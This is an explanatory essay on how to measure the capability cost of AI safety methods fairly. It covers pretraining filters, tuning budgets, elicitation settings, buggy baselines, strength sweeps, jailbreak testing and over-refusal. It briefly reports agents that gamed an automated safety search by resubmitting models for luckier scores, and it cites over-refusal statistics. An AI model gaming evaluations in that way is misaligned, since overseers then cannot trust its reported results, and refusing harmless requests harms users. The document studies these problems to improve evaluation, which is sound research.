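O'Brien and colleagues wanted to make models with too little knowledge to help with biological weapons, even after someone retrains them. Developers of open-weight models need this because anyone can download and alter such a model. The researchers trained an unfiltered control and four filtered models from scratch, with the same architecture and training settings. They trained each one on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens from a second mixture with more scientific papers and worked questions.

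The filter searches each document for 6,178 technical terms. The strict version removes every document with two or more of them, which was 8.42% of those in the first stage. The milder version passes those documents to a small classifier, which clears many of them. To keep the total at 550 billion tokens, the researchers repeated text. When they used the classifier in the second stage, they instead added documents that the keyword search had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This kept the share of scientific text about the same.

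In the table below, the hazard questions test knowledge of biology that could be relevant to weapons, so a lower score is better, and guessing gets 25%. The others are general tests: MMLU covers 57 academic and professional subjects, PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, LAMBADA tests predicting the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests choosing the likely continuation of a situation.

| Filter in first / second stage | Hazard questions | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average of general tests |
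|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 | 56.0 |
| Strict / strict | 35.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| Strict / mild | 34.0 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 | 57.9 |
| Mild / mild | 35.3 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 | 57.4 |
| Mild / strict | 36.8 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 | 56.2 |

The model with the strict filter followed by the mild one scored 1.8 points above the control, but this is weak evidence of a negative tax because nearly all of the gain comes from LAMBADA. Without LAMBADA, the control averages 59.0 and the filtered model 59.2. In another set of results in the same paper, the control scored 51.9 on LAMBADA instead of 47.1, and the overall gain shrinks to half a point. O'Brien and colleagues rightly claim only that they saw no loss of unrelated capabilities.

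The MMLU scores are more consistent. All four filtered models scored below the control, and the two that used the strict filter in the second stage each lost about 1.7 points. So strict filtering in the second stage may impose a small tax on academic knowledge, while the milder filter's tax is too small to detect.

The researchers also checked whether the filtered models did badly on hazard questions only because they had less practice with multiple-choice tests. They trained the control and one filtered model further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that contained the blocked terms. Both gained about 2 points on the hazard questions, and the filtered model stayed about 10 points behind, so lack of practice does not explain the gap.

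The filtered models saw some documents twice, so the comparison did not match the amount of distinct text. It also lacked a control with the same share of documents removed at random, so the small drop on MMLU could come from losing biology text or from losing text of any kind. The unfiltered control was not trained longer to match the compute spent on filtering, but 0.83% more training would hardly have changed its scores.

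In return for this small tax, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text. They could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. A later paper, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), reports a better trade-off from removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. The tax that O'Brien and colleagues measured is therefore specific to their filter and may be higher than filtering requires.

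### Adding documents about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* tested whether models behave better if their training text describes AI systems behaving well. The researchers used other language models to write millions of articles, stories and papers in which an AI faces a dilemma and chooses the safe action. These made up about 1% of the training text for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The control was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, taken after its first 500 billion tokens of training and then trained on another 50 billion in a new second stage.

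Both models then answered dilemmas with one safe and one unsafe option. The control chose the unsafe option 45% of the time and the treated model 9%. Because the researchers had based the documents on these dilemmas, they also tested both models on 1,503 others that had no corresponding documents. The rates were 40% for the control and 6% for the treated model, so the treated model had not simply memorised the answers.

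To measure capability, the researchers gave every model the same fine-tuning and averaged its scores on seven benchmarks. They also trained models on documents in which the AI chooses the unsafe action. Apart from the AI's choice, these documents are similar enough to the safe ones to show the effect of adding synthetic text, though they are far from neutral.

| When the documents went in | No added documents | Safe AI | Unsafe AI |
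|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | 49 | 45 | 46 |
| Second stage only | 49 | 47 | 48 |
| An extra 1 billion tokens at the end | 49 | 47 | 49 |

The paper reports a loss of 2 to 4 points and calls the safety tax minimal. When the documents were added throughout training, those about safe AI led to a 4-point loss and those about unsafe AI to a 3-point loss, so only 1 point seems to come from the safe content. On PIQA, the two kinds of document gave almost identical scores: 55 and 54 when added throughout training, and 58 for both when added during the second stage, compared with 66 for the control. This suggests that the synthetic text caused the loss, whether or not the AI in it behaved safely.

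Another result complicates this explanation. When the researchers added the safe documents throughout a training set from which they had removed most discussion of AI, the PIQA score stayed at 66, but the score on GSM8K's maths problems fell from 35 to 24. It is hard to see why the same documents would harm physical reasoning in one model and arithmetic in another. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, and adding documents throughout also reshuffled the training text, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

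The models had the same architecture and fine-tuning, but their token budgets are less clear. The paper's overview lists 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents on top of the 550 billion tokens that the control received, while its table of training settings lists 550 billion for every model. The treated model was therefore trained on either 1% more tokens than the control or 1% less ordinary text. Neither difference is likely to explain a drop of 4 points.

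The mismatch is clearer for the models that got the documents at the end of training. They trained on an extra 1 billion tokens, half synthetic and half repeated from the second stage, that the control did not get. The model with unsafe documents also got an extra 1 billion tokens, and the model with safe documents scored 2 points lower than it did.

The cost of training should also include writing the documents. The researchers paid about $500 per billion tokens for documents bought from OpenAI and Google. At that price, 5.5 billion tokens would cost about $2,750, which is 8% of the $35,000 it took to train a model, although the documents make up only 1% of its text. Adding documents only at the end requires a tenth as many. After fine-tuning, the model trained this way chose the unsafe option 15% of the time, compared with 13% for the model that had documents throughout. It also lost 2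 fewer points of capability, so on these figures it has a lower alignment tax and is nearly as safe.

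## Matching tuning and test conditions

A comparison between two models can be unfair even when they have the same compute, parameters and data. The researchers may have tried fifty training configurations for one model and three for the other, or tested both with a prompt format that only one had learned. Either problem can change a score by more than the alignment tax the researchers want to measure.

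### Why more attempts give a better score

Before training a model, researchers have to choose its hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate and the number of steps. Nobody knows the best values in advance, so researchers tune them by training several versions of the model, scoring each one on validation data set aside for this purpose, and keeping the best.

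Suppose a safety method has no effect on capability. Across all the configurations someone might try, the treated model and the control both average 60 on a test, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 3 attempts will average 61.7 and the best of 50 will average 64.5. A team that gave the treated model 50 attempts and the control 3 would therefore report, on average, a tax of about −2.8 points, although the true tax is zero. The treated model would score higher 94% of the time, because the best of the 53 runs is equally likely to be any of them, and 50 of them belong to the treated model.

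Tuning each model separately with the same budget is safer than using the same hyperparameters for both. Shared hyperparameters will probably make whichever model they were not tuned on look worse than it could be. Researchers also have to decide whether to equalise the number of tuning runs or the total compute. If a run of the treated model takes 40% more compute, 50 runs of it use as much compute as 70 runs of the control.

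### The expected-best-score curve

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report the score they would expect after any given amount of tuning, instead of only the best score they found. This takes no extra training if they chose the configurations at random and kept all the results. For n attempts,

E[best of n] = Σ v × ( P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ )

The sum runs over the observed scores v, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of attempts that scored v or less. Raising that share to the power n gives the chance that all n attempts score v or less. Subtracting the chance that they all score below v leaves the chance that the best score is exactly v.

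Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula gives results that are slightly too low, because it treats the n attempts as draws that can pick the same run twice. Their correction averages the best scores from every possible set of n different runs. The table applies both methods to five invented scores: 50, 52, 55, 58 and 60.

| Attempts (n) | Original formula | Corrected formula |
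|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 57.1 | 57.6 |
| 3 | 58.1 | 58.9 |
| 4 | 58.7 | 59.6 |
| 5 | 59.1 | 60.0 |

The error grows as n approaches the number of runs. In a simulation based on real results from two document classifiers, Tang and colleagues found that with 25 runs the original formula ranked the classifiers in the wrong order once n reached 20.

Which model scores higher can depend on the tuning budget. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random configurations each of logistic regression (a simple statistical method) and a neural network for rating the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than 10 configurations, and the neural network did after that. In another comparison, the best of three methods changed twice as tuning time increased from under two hours to ten days.

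An alignment tax can depend on the tuning budget in the same way. Subtracting the treated model's curve from the control's gives the performance tax at each level of tuning. If the tax is 3 points after five attempts and zero after fifty, the safety method does not reduce what the model can do, but it takes more compute and time to tune. Few papers contain enough detail to draw such a curve. Dodge and colleagues checked fifty language-processing papers from a 2018 conference against their list of what to report, and none included everything on it.

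### A baseline that had trained for too long

Tuning once accounted for most of the apparent progress in adversarial training, an area of safety research. Adversarial training makes image classifiers more robust by training them on pictures altered slightly to fool them. Several later papers proposed improvements to the basic method. One of the best known, TRADES, reported an error rate of 43.4% on altered pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

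Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, reran the basic method and tracked its error on test images throughout training. The error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end. TRADES would therefore appear to have an 8-point advantage over the basic method's final model, but none over the same method stopped at its best point. TRADES also relied on early stopping, and its error reached 50.6% when Rice and colleagues let it run to the end.

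It is easy to forget that the number of training steps is a hyperparameter, because people usually train image classifiers for as long as they can. Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point using the test images, which makes both methods seem a little better than they are but treats them equally. They measured robustness, the safety side of the comparison, but a control trained past its best point would make a safety method's effect on capability look better in the same way.

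### Fixed rules for tuning

AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms, sets its tuning rules before anyone competes. Entrants can change the algorithm but not the model or the data, and the benchmark measures how long each algorithm takes to reach a target score on fixed hardware. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) describes two sets of rules. Under external tuning, entrants declare a range for each hyperparameter, the organisers try a fixed number of configurations from those ranges, and only the fastest counts for each task. Under self-tuning, any time spent searching for good values counts towards the result. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports that the first competition gave self-tuning entries three times as long to finish as externally tuned ones.

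Both rules would work for measuring an alignment tax. External tuning suits fine-tuning, where a developer can afford many runs and will probably do them. The researchers would publish the tuning ranges for both models in advance and draw the same number of configurations from each. Self-tuning better matches a large pretraining run, which a company may be able to afford only once. The researchers would use what they had learned from smaller models to fix one configuration for each model, putting equal effort into each choice.

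The latest AlgoPerf results show how strong a carefully tuned baseline can be. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) ran 13 self-tuning entries on nine tasks, including translation, speech recognition and language modelling. Each entry had to use the same configuration on every task, except for batch size, the number of examples processed at a time. An entry called AdEMAMix came second, but its settings delayed its new feature for so long that it was in effect AdamW, the standard algorithm that many newer ones claim to beat. Another AdEMAMix entry without that delay ranked lower.

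Even with fixed rules, researchers still have to choose a target. The Muon algorithm ranked sixth on the official targets but first when Kasimbeg and colleagues made them 12% easier, because it had narrowly missed several of the official ones. Similarly, whether a safety method passes a capability threshold could depend on where researchers set it.

### When AI agents search for the safety method

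AI agents can now try far more versions of a safety method than people would. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures, such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents proposed a training method, tested it on a small open model using about half an hour of GPU time, saw the model's safety scores and tried again. They tested 44 to 221 methods for each failure. The winning methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's safety scores and perfect ones.

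The control was the original model, with no training and no search. A search of 150 attempts takes about 75 GPU-hours, even though the winning method needs only half an hour. The best of 150 equally good methods will also score about 2.65 standard deviations above their average through luck alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their result is "biased upwards" for this reason. A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score.

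Most of the safety gains are too large to be luck, and the leading method for every failure also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The comparison with human researchers is weaker. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. But the 85% is an average of the best methods from several searches, while the 20% is an average of proposals from six people, who had no chance to revise them after seeing results. The best automated method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

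The effect on capability is also less clear than the summary suggests. Anthropic writes that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", and the agents' reported methods did pass the three required capability tests. But scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell with the methods for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The method for reward hacking lost 10 points on the maths problems of GSM8K. Chen and colleagues explain that the tests have so few questions that they only reject losses of more than about 11 to 13 points. A search also favours methods that were lucky on these tests, because those with unluckily low scores are rejected. Retesting the selected method on new questions would remove that bias.

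A matched baseline for this study would be neutral fine-tuning with its own search, in which the same agents make 150 attempts with the same GPU time and capability filter. Comparing the best result from each search would show how much of the drop on IFEval comes from the safety content.

### Prompts, sampling and token limits

Elicitation means the prompts, sampling settings and answer parsing that testers use to draw out what a model can do. Safety training often changes how a model responds to these, so identical settings may suit one model better than the other. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues measured how much the settings matter in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) by testing nine reasoning models on maths problems and changing one setting at a time.

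A chat template is the message layout a chat model learns during fine-tuning, with markers for the start and end of each message. A base model may never have seen it. If testers use the template for both models, the base model may do badly for reasons unrelated to its ability, and the safety-trained model will seem to have lost nothing. If they leave the template out, the safety-trained model may do badly, which creates a false tax. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that fine-tuned models consistently did worse without a template, but also noted that some base models do better without one.

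Few-shot examples are sample questions with answers that testers put at the start of a prompt. They show a base model what kind of answer to give, which a fine-tuned model has usually learned already. Leaving them out therefore tends to lower the control's score and hide an alignment tax. Testers can run both models with and without examples and use the better result for each.

Sampling temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one, which it always picks at zero. When Hochlehnert and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points. It varied by up to 8 points with top-p, a related setting that excludes unlikely tokens. Safety training can change how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, so a temperature that suited the original model may no longer be best. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the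 best values for each model. This is also tuning, so the original and safety-trained models need the same number of tries, on questions that are not part of the final test.

Answer parsing is how a program finds the final answer in a model's reply and checks whether it is right. A strict parser may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Chen and colleagues' test for GSM8K takes the last number in the reply, which works for most models. But if safety training taught a model to end with a warning that contained a number, the parser would mark a correct solution wrong. Training can also raise a score merely by teaching a model to put its answer in the place the parser reads, which can hide a real loss of skill. Reading a sample of the replies marked wrong, from both models, is a quick way to catch either error.

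Testers also limit the number of tokens a model can write. The models that Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed had limits ranging from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens in their original tests. Suppose a safety-trained model spends 500 tokens considering whether a request is harmful before it starts on a maths problem that takes 1,600. A limit of 2,000 tokens would cut it off before it answered, and the result would look like a loss of mathematical ability. With a limit of 32,000 it would get the answer right, and the only tax would be the extra tokens. Testers can measure both the loss of ability and the extra tokens by giving the model and its baseline the same generous limit and reporting the average number of tokens each one used. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists unequal test budgets among three reasons to doubt many reported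 gains in reasoning.

The same model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, varied by up to 8 points between computer clusters. Two testing programs both gave one model 26.6%, but gave another 22.2% and 17.7%, so the choice of program doubled the gap between the models. Some of that difference is probably chance, since each figure averages only three runs and one problem is worth 3.3 points. Across 20 runs that differed only in their random seed, the standard deviation was between 5 and 15 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks this small. Running both models on the same machine with the same software removes the differences caused by hardware and software, with almost no extra effort.

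### Starting models that scored too low

Several well-known results weakened when Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models in a common setup, with the best sampling settings for each. The three OpenRS models were made by training a small reasoning model with reinforcement learning, and had reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks. In the retest, they scored 28.9, 29.7 and 31.3 on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7 for the starting model. Other gains held up, including those of DeepScaleR, which was trained from the same model. It scored 37.0 and also did better than the starting model on the following year's problems.

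In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked at seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. They compared each paper's reported score for the starting model with the developer's official figure or with a standardised test such as Hochlehnert and colleagues'. Most of the papers reported scores that were much too low, which made the gains from training look larger. In several cases the trained model was worse than the starting model under proper testing. Chandak and colleagues attribute the low scores to unsuitable prompt formats, poor parsing, the wrong temperature, short token limits and missing few-shot examples.

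Their leading example is *Spurious Rewards*, which reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved greatly at maths even when its rewards were random. The paper put the starting model at about 49% on the MATH-500 test, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%.

| Reward during training | Reported gain over the starting model | Gain if the starting model scores 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| For correct answers | 28.8 | about 13 |
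| For incorrect answers | 24.6 | about 9 |
| At random | 21.4 | about 6 |
| For correct format only | 16.4 | about 1 |

The last column assumes that better testing would raise the starting model's score but not the trained models' scores. That is uncertain, because better prompts and parsing might raise all of them. Settling this would require testing the starting and trained models in the same setup, and the papers had not released the trained models. The audit therefore shows that the published comparisons can't establish how large the gains were, but it doesn't prove that the gains were false. The format result is the most suggestive, because training a model only to lay out its answers properly raised its score by 16 points, about as much as the difference between the two measurements of the starting model. A safety method that happened to teach the same layout would appear to have a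 large negative tax.

### Refusals and factuality

Many capability tests count a refusal as a wrong answer. If safety training makes a model decline some harmless biology questions, its biology score will fall even though it has lost no knowledge. These refusals still hurt users, but they need a different remedy from lost knowledge. Testers can distinguish the two by counting refusals separately from wrong answers.

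Leaving the refusals out causes the opposite problem, because a model can then raise its score by declining questions that are difficult for it. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested methods for making language models state fewer falsehoods. They applied each method to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and asked it 1,000 short factual questions. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

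| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34 | 154 | 812 | 3.4% | 18.1% |
| With FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 | 3.2% | 21.5% |
| With FactGRPO | 52 | 534 | 414 | 5.2% | 8.9% |
| With FAITH | 49 | 951 | 0 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

FLAME seems to improve the model if the score covers only attempted questions, although the model gave two fewer correct answers. FactGRPO seems to improve the model if the score covers all questions, but it added 380 wrong answers and only 18 correct ones. A control that guesses and a treated model that abstains could easily have the same knowledge but very different scores.

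Amatya and colleagues had also rebuilt five factuality methods in their original setups, as closely as the published code and descriptions allowed. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results.

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, factual accuracy of biographies | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| FLAME, how often judges preferred its answers to those of a model with ordinary alignment training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
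| FactAlign, gain in factuality after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, accuracy on attempted short questions, before and after | 1.9 → 4.6 | 2.0 → 5.7 |
| FAITH, average gain in precision | +1.2 | +0.3 |

FLAME claimed that improving factuality did not reduce helpfulness. A preference rate of 51.2% for the factual model supports that claim, since 50% would be a tie. At 37.7%, the factual model clearly loses, so the gain in factuality came with an alignment tax. KnowRL's figures were reproduced, but its model declined most of the questions, and the score excluded those.

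The fifth method, FactGRPO, had a much smaller training budget in the reproduction than in the original, so its failure to match the published gains is weak evidence against the method. The other reproductions also involved substitutions. Amatya and colleagues had to replace FLAME's unreleased reward models and a judge that was no longer available, which could account for part of the drop in helpfulness. When they tested the FactAlign model released by its developers, it improved on its baseline. Their own version, trained without some of the original data, did not, and the developers had found nearly the same result when they left that data out.

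In the shared setup, where each method ran once with the same base model, no method substantially improved factuality. Two reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 18 and 25 points. The scoring rules often mattered more than the methods. For example, FAITH taught the model to answer in a word or a sentence, so many of its replies contained no factual claims to check. On one set of instructions, its precision was 10% if the testers scored replies without claims as zero and 78% if they excluded them.

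### Software that weakens only the baseline

A control can also be too weak because the software that trained it has a bug. The usual way to train a reasoning model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards correct answers. Several papers reported better results from mixing the two stages than from running them in sequence. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of that advantage to two bugs in widely used training software.

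The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a library that helps large models fit into limited memory. It splits each batch of examples into smaller pieces and adds up the corrections from all the pieces before updating the model. In one common configuration, DeepSpeed used the corrections from the first piece and discarded the rest. It did so without any error message from September 2024 until Limozin and colleagues reported it. The new mixed methods ran on other software, so the bug affected only the baselines.

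The other bug was in how the software averaged the loss. Suppose one piece of a batch has 100 answer tokens with an average loss of 2.0 and another has 900 with an average loss of 1.0. The average over all the tokens is 1.1, but the software averaged the two averages and got 1.5. Tokens in short answers therefore counted more than tokens in long ones. Safety datasets often mix short refusals with long answers, so this bug could make a model learn refusals more strongly than its developers intended.

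Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs one at a time and retrained the baseline three times for each version. As a check, they also trained it with independent software called verl.

| Fine-tuned baseline | Average score |
|---|---|
| With both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Trained with verl | 53.8 |

Adding reinforcement learning to the corrected baseline gave an average of 57.0 on six maths benchmarks, 3.8 points above the best published result for a mixed method. A shorter version of the sequence scored 55.6 and used about half as much training compute as the least compute-intensive mixed method in the compute comparison. One mixed method, SRFT, still scored higher on tests outside mathematics, at 62.5 against 59.9. Limozin and colleagues also point out that mixing the stages might still help a model that had already been properly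 fine-tuned, which none of the papers had tried.

The baseline for SRFT had a tuning problem instead. SRFT's developers had trained it with a learning rate ten times lower than the other papers used, a larger batch and a different schedule. Limozin and colleagues got a baseline score of 48.3 with these settings and 53.8 with the other papers' settings, which reduced SRFT's lead over plain fine-tuning from 7.6 points to 2.1. Poor settings had lowered this baseline's score by almost exactly as much as the two bugs had lowered the others. A second tuning run would have revealed the poor settings, but the bugs would have affected every run in the same software. Limozin and colleagues found the bugs by training the same baseline in two independent programs and comparing the losses.

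## Comparing methods at equal safety

A safety method that leaves a model unchanged has no performance tax, but it also adds no safety. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports a less extreme tradeoff in its comparison of ways to make a model refuse harmful requests. The rival methods it tested kept the model fully useful only at low strengths, and the model became less useful as they blocked more attacks. A comparison at equal safety therefore has to test each method at several strengths.

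### Varying the strength

Most methods have a setting that controls how far they change the model. In safety fine-tuning, the setting can be the number of training steps or the share of safety examples in the data. In RLHF, it is the size of the KL penalty. Steering methods add a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs, and researchers can scale that vector up or down.

A strength sweep tests the model at several values of the method's strength setting. Each result is a point on a graph of safety against capability. If one version of a method is both less safe and less capable than another, the researchers drop it. The remaining points form the safety-capability frontier, which is the best capability the method reached at each level of safety. The performance tax at a given safety level is the control's capability minus the frontier's capability at that level.

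Suppose a control scores 50 for safety and 60 for capability, and researchers test two invented methods at three strengths each.

| Strength | Method A: safety | Method A: capability | Method B: safety | Method B: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 65 | 59 | 75 | 59 |
| Medium | 80 | 56.5 | 90 | 57 |
| Strong | 90 | 53 | 95 | 55 |

At a safety score of 90, A loses 7 points and B loses 3. But if A's developers publish their weak setting and B's developers publish their medium one, A appears to lose 1 point and B 3. Dividing the loss by the safety gained doesn't correct the mistake. A lost 1 point for 15 points of safety (0.067 each) and B lost 3 for 40 (0.075 each), so A still looks better. The ratio is usually lower for a method measured at a lower safety score, because each further point of safety tends to bring a larger loss than the last. B also loses less than A at A's published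 safety score of 65, where a straight line between the control and B's weak setting puts B's loss at about 0.6 points.

A straight line between two tested strengths gives only an estimate of the results between them, so researchers should test more strengths near the safety level they care about. They shouldn't extend the line past the strongest version they tested. Two frontiers can also cross, with one method having a lower alignment tax at modest safety and the other at high safety, so researchers should choose the level before seeing the results or publish both curves.

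Some sweeps don't need a new training run for every point. Changing a steering strength takes no training, and averaging the weights of the original and safety-trained models, a rival method, gives a whole curve from one training run. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) got its curves from six checkpoints saved during each training run. A sweep over the KL penalty or the share of safety data does need a new run for every point.

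A stronger setting does not always make a model safer. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), a steering strength of 2.0 worked best on two reasoning models, and at 2.5 part of the safety gain disappeared. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) swept the main setting of DPO, a method that trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The order of training mattered, and when the setting changed, models that had been aligned too strongly did not recover what they had lost. A sweep should therefore start each strength from a fresh copy of the original model and repeat it with several random seeds. Both methods in a comparison also need the same number of tested versions, since a frontier consists of the best results.

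### Testing both models equally hard

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) distinguishes capability tests, which can show what a system can do, from safety tests, which have to provide evidence of what nobody can make it do. If testers fail to get a harmful answer, the model may be safe or they may not have tried hard enough. A comparison is therefore fair only if testers try equally hard to get harmful answers from both models.

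Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined an earlier comparison of two jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safety training. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, but the first came from picking the most promising of 392 answers to each request and the second from a single answer. If a model gives a harmful answer only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. A control would likewise look far less safe than a treated model if testers gave the control more attempts. The effort spent searching for attacks also matters. An attack that someone developed against the control may fail on the treated model only because nobody adapted it.

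The automatic judge that labels answers as harmful can be unfair too:

measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught) × (true rate) + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both give harmful answers half the time, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. It catches 90% of the second system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones. The measured rates of harmful answers are therefore 46% and 60%, although the systems are equally safe. Safety training often changes a model's style, so a similar false difference could easily appear between a treated model and its control. Testers can check for this by having people label a sample of answers from each model and reporting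 the judge's error rates separately for each.

A model can also seem safe because it is incompetent. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reran AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks AI agents to carry out harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B ranked as the safest of 18 models by this measure, but it had the second-lowest score on a test of graduate-level science. An intervention that damaged a model's tool use would also make it seem safer, so testers should count refusals separately from failed attempts.

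The safety tests should also be held out, meaning that developers didn't use them for training or for choosing the strength. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) shows how much familiar tests can miss. It steered models to stop refusing harmless requests. The models still refused most harmful requests of the kind used to build the steering method, but their refusals collapsed under adversarial attack.

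### Counting over-refusal as a cost

The easiest way to make a model refuse more harmful requests is to make it refuse more requests of all kinds. The comparison should therefore count over-refusal, which means refusing or weakening answers to harmless requests, as part of the alignment tax. Many capability benchmarks don't measure over-refusal, because questions such as maths problems rarely resemble harmful requests.

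*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both kinds of failure in 21 open models. The figures below come from OR-Bench, which consists mostly of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
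| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Among these five, DeepSeek, Qwen and Falcon are on the frontier. Qwen does better than Llama and Airavata on both measures. Across all 21 models the two failures were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), so a high refusal rate is poor evidence of safety.

Models differ in training data, size and much else, which can hide a trade-off within each one between refusing harmful requests and over-refusal. A comparison across models therefore can't establish that a developer can make a given model refuse more harmful requests without any over-refusal. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found this pattern in 72 models. Unsafe behaviour and over-refusal were not correlated overall, but within families of generally safe models, the more cautious versions tended to refuse more harmless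 instructions. A strength sweep on a single model avoids the problem because everything else stays the same.

Refusals also come in degrees. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) sorts answers to harmless requests into helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, and counts the last two as over-refusal. A stricter count would add unhelpful compliance, since a vague answer can be as useless as a refusal. Some answers are unhelpful only because the model is weak, but the control gives such answers too, so subtracting its rate removes them from the comparison.

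Merging safety and over-refusal into one number can reward a model that makes no distinctions at all. In R-Judge, another benchmark that Wang and colleagues reran, models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. Answering "unsafe" every time scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. A clearer comparison fixes the rate of harmful answers and reports capability loss and over-refusal side by side. *BarrierSteer* (2026) does most of this by listing attack success, over-refusal, general knowledge and maths scores for each steering strength.

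### Safety tests that measure capability

Comparing methods at equal safety also fails if the safety test mostly measures capability. Matching methods on safety score would then also match them on much of their capability, so there would be little difference left to measure.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found that this was common among the safety benchmarks of the time. They combined twelve capability benchmarks into a single score for each of 26 chat models, weighting the benchmarks so that the score captured as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71%. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Higher scores are safer in every row.

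| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks written by another model | −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
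| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. Ren and colleagues used the term safetywashing for the misuse of such benchmarks to present capability gains as safety progress. They recommended reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability, since it was hard to guess in advance. For example, two measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations of 0.96 and 0.20.

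These are correlations across models, and they don't establish what happens when a developer changes one model. A benchmark that tracks capability across models may still detect a real safety gain in a model whose capability stays the same. The reverse is also possible, so it is safest to check whether neutral fine-tuning changes the safety score.

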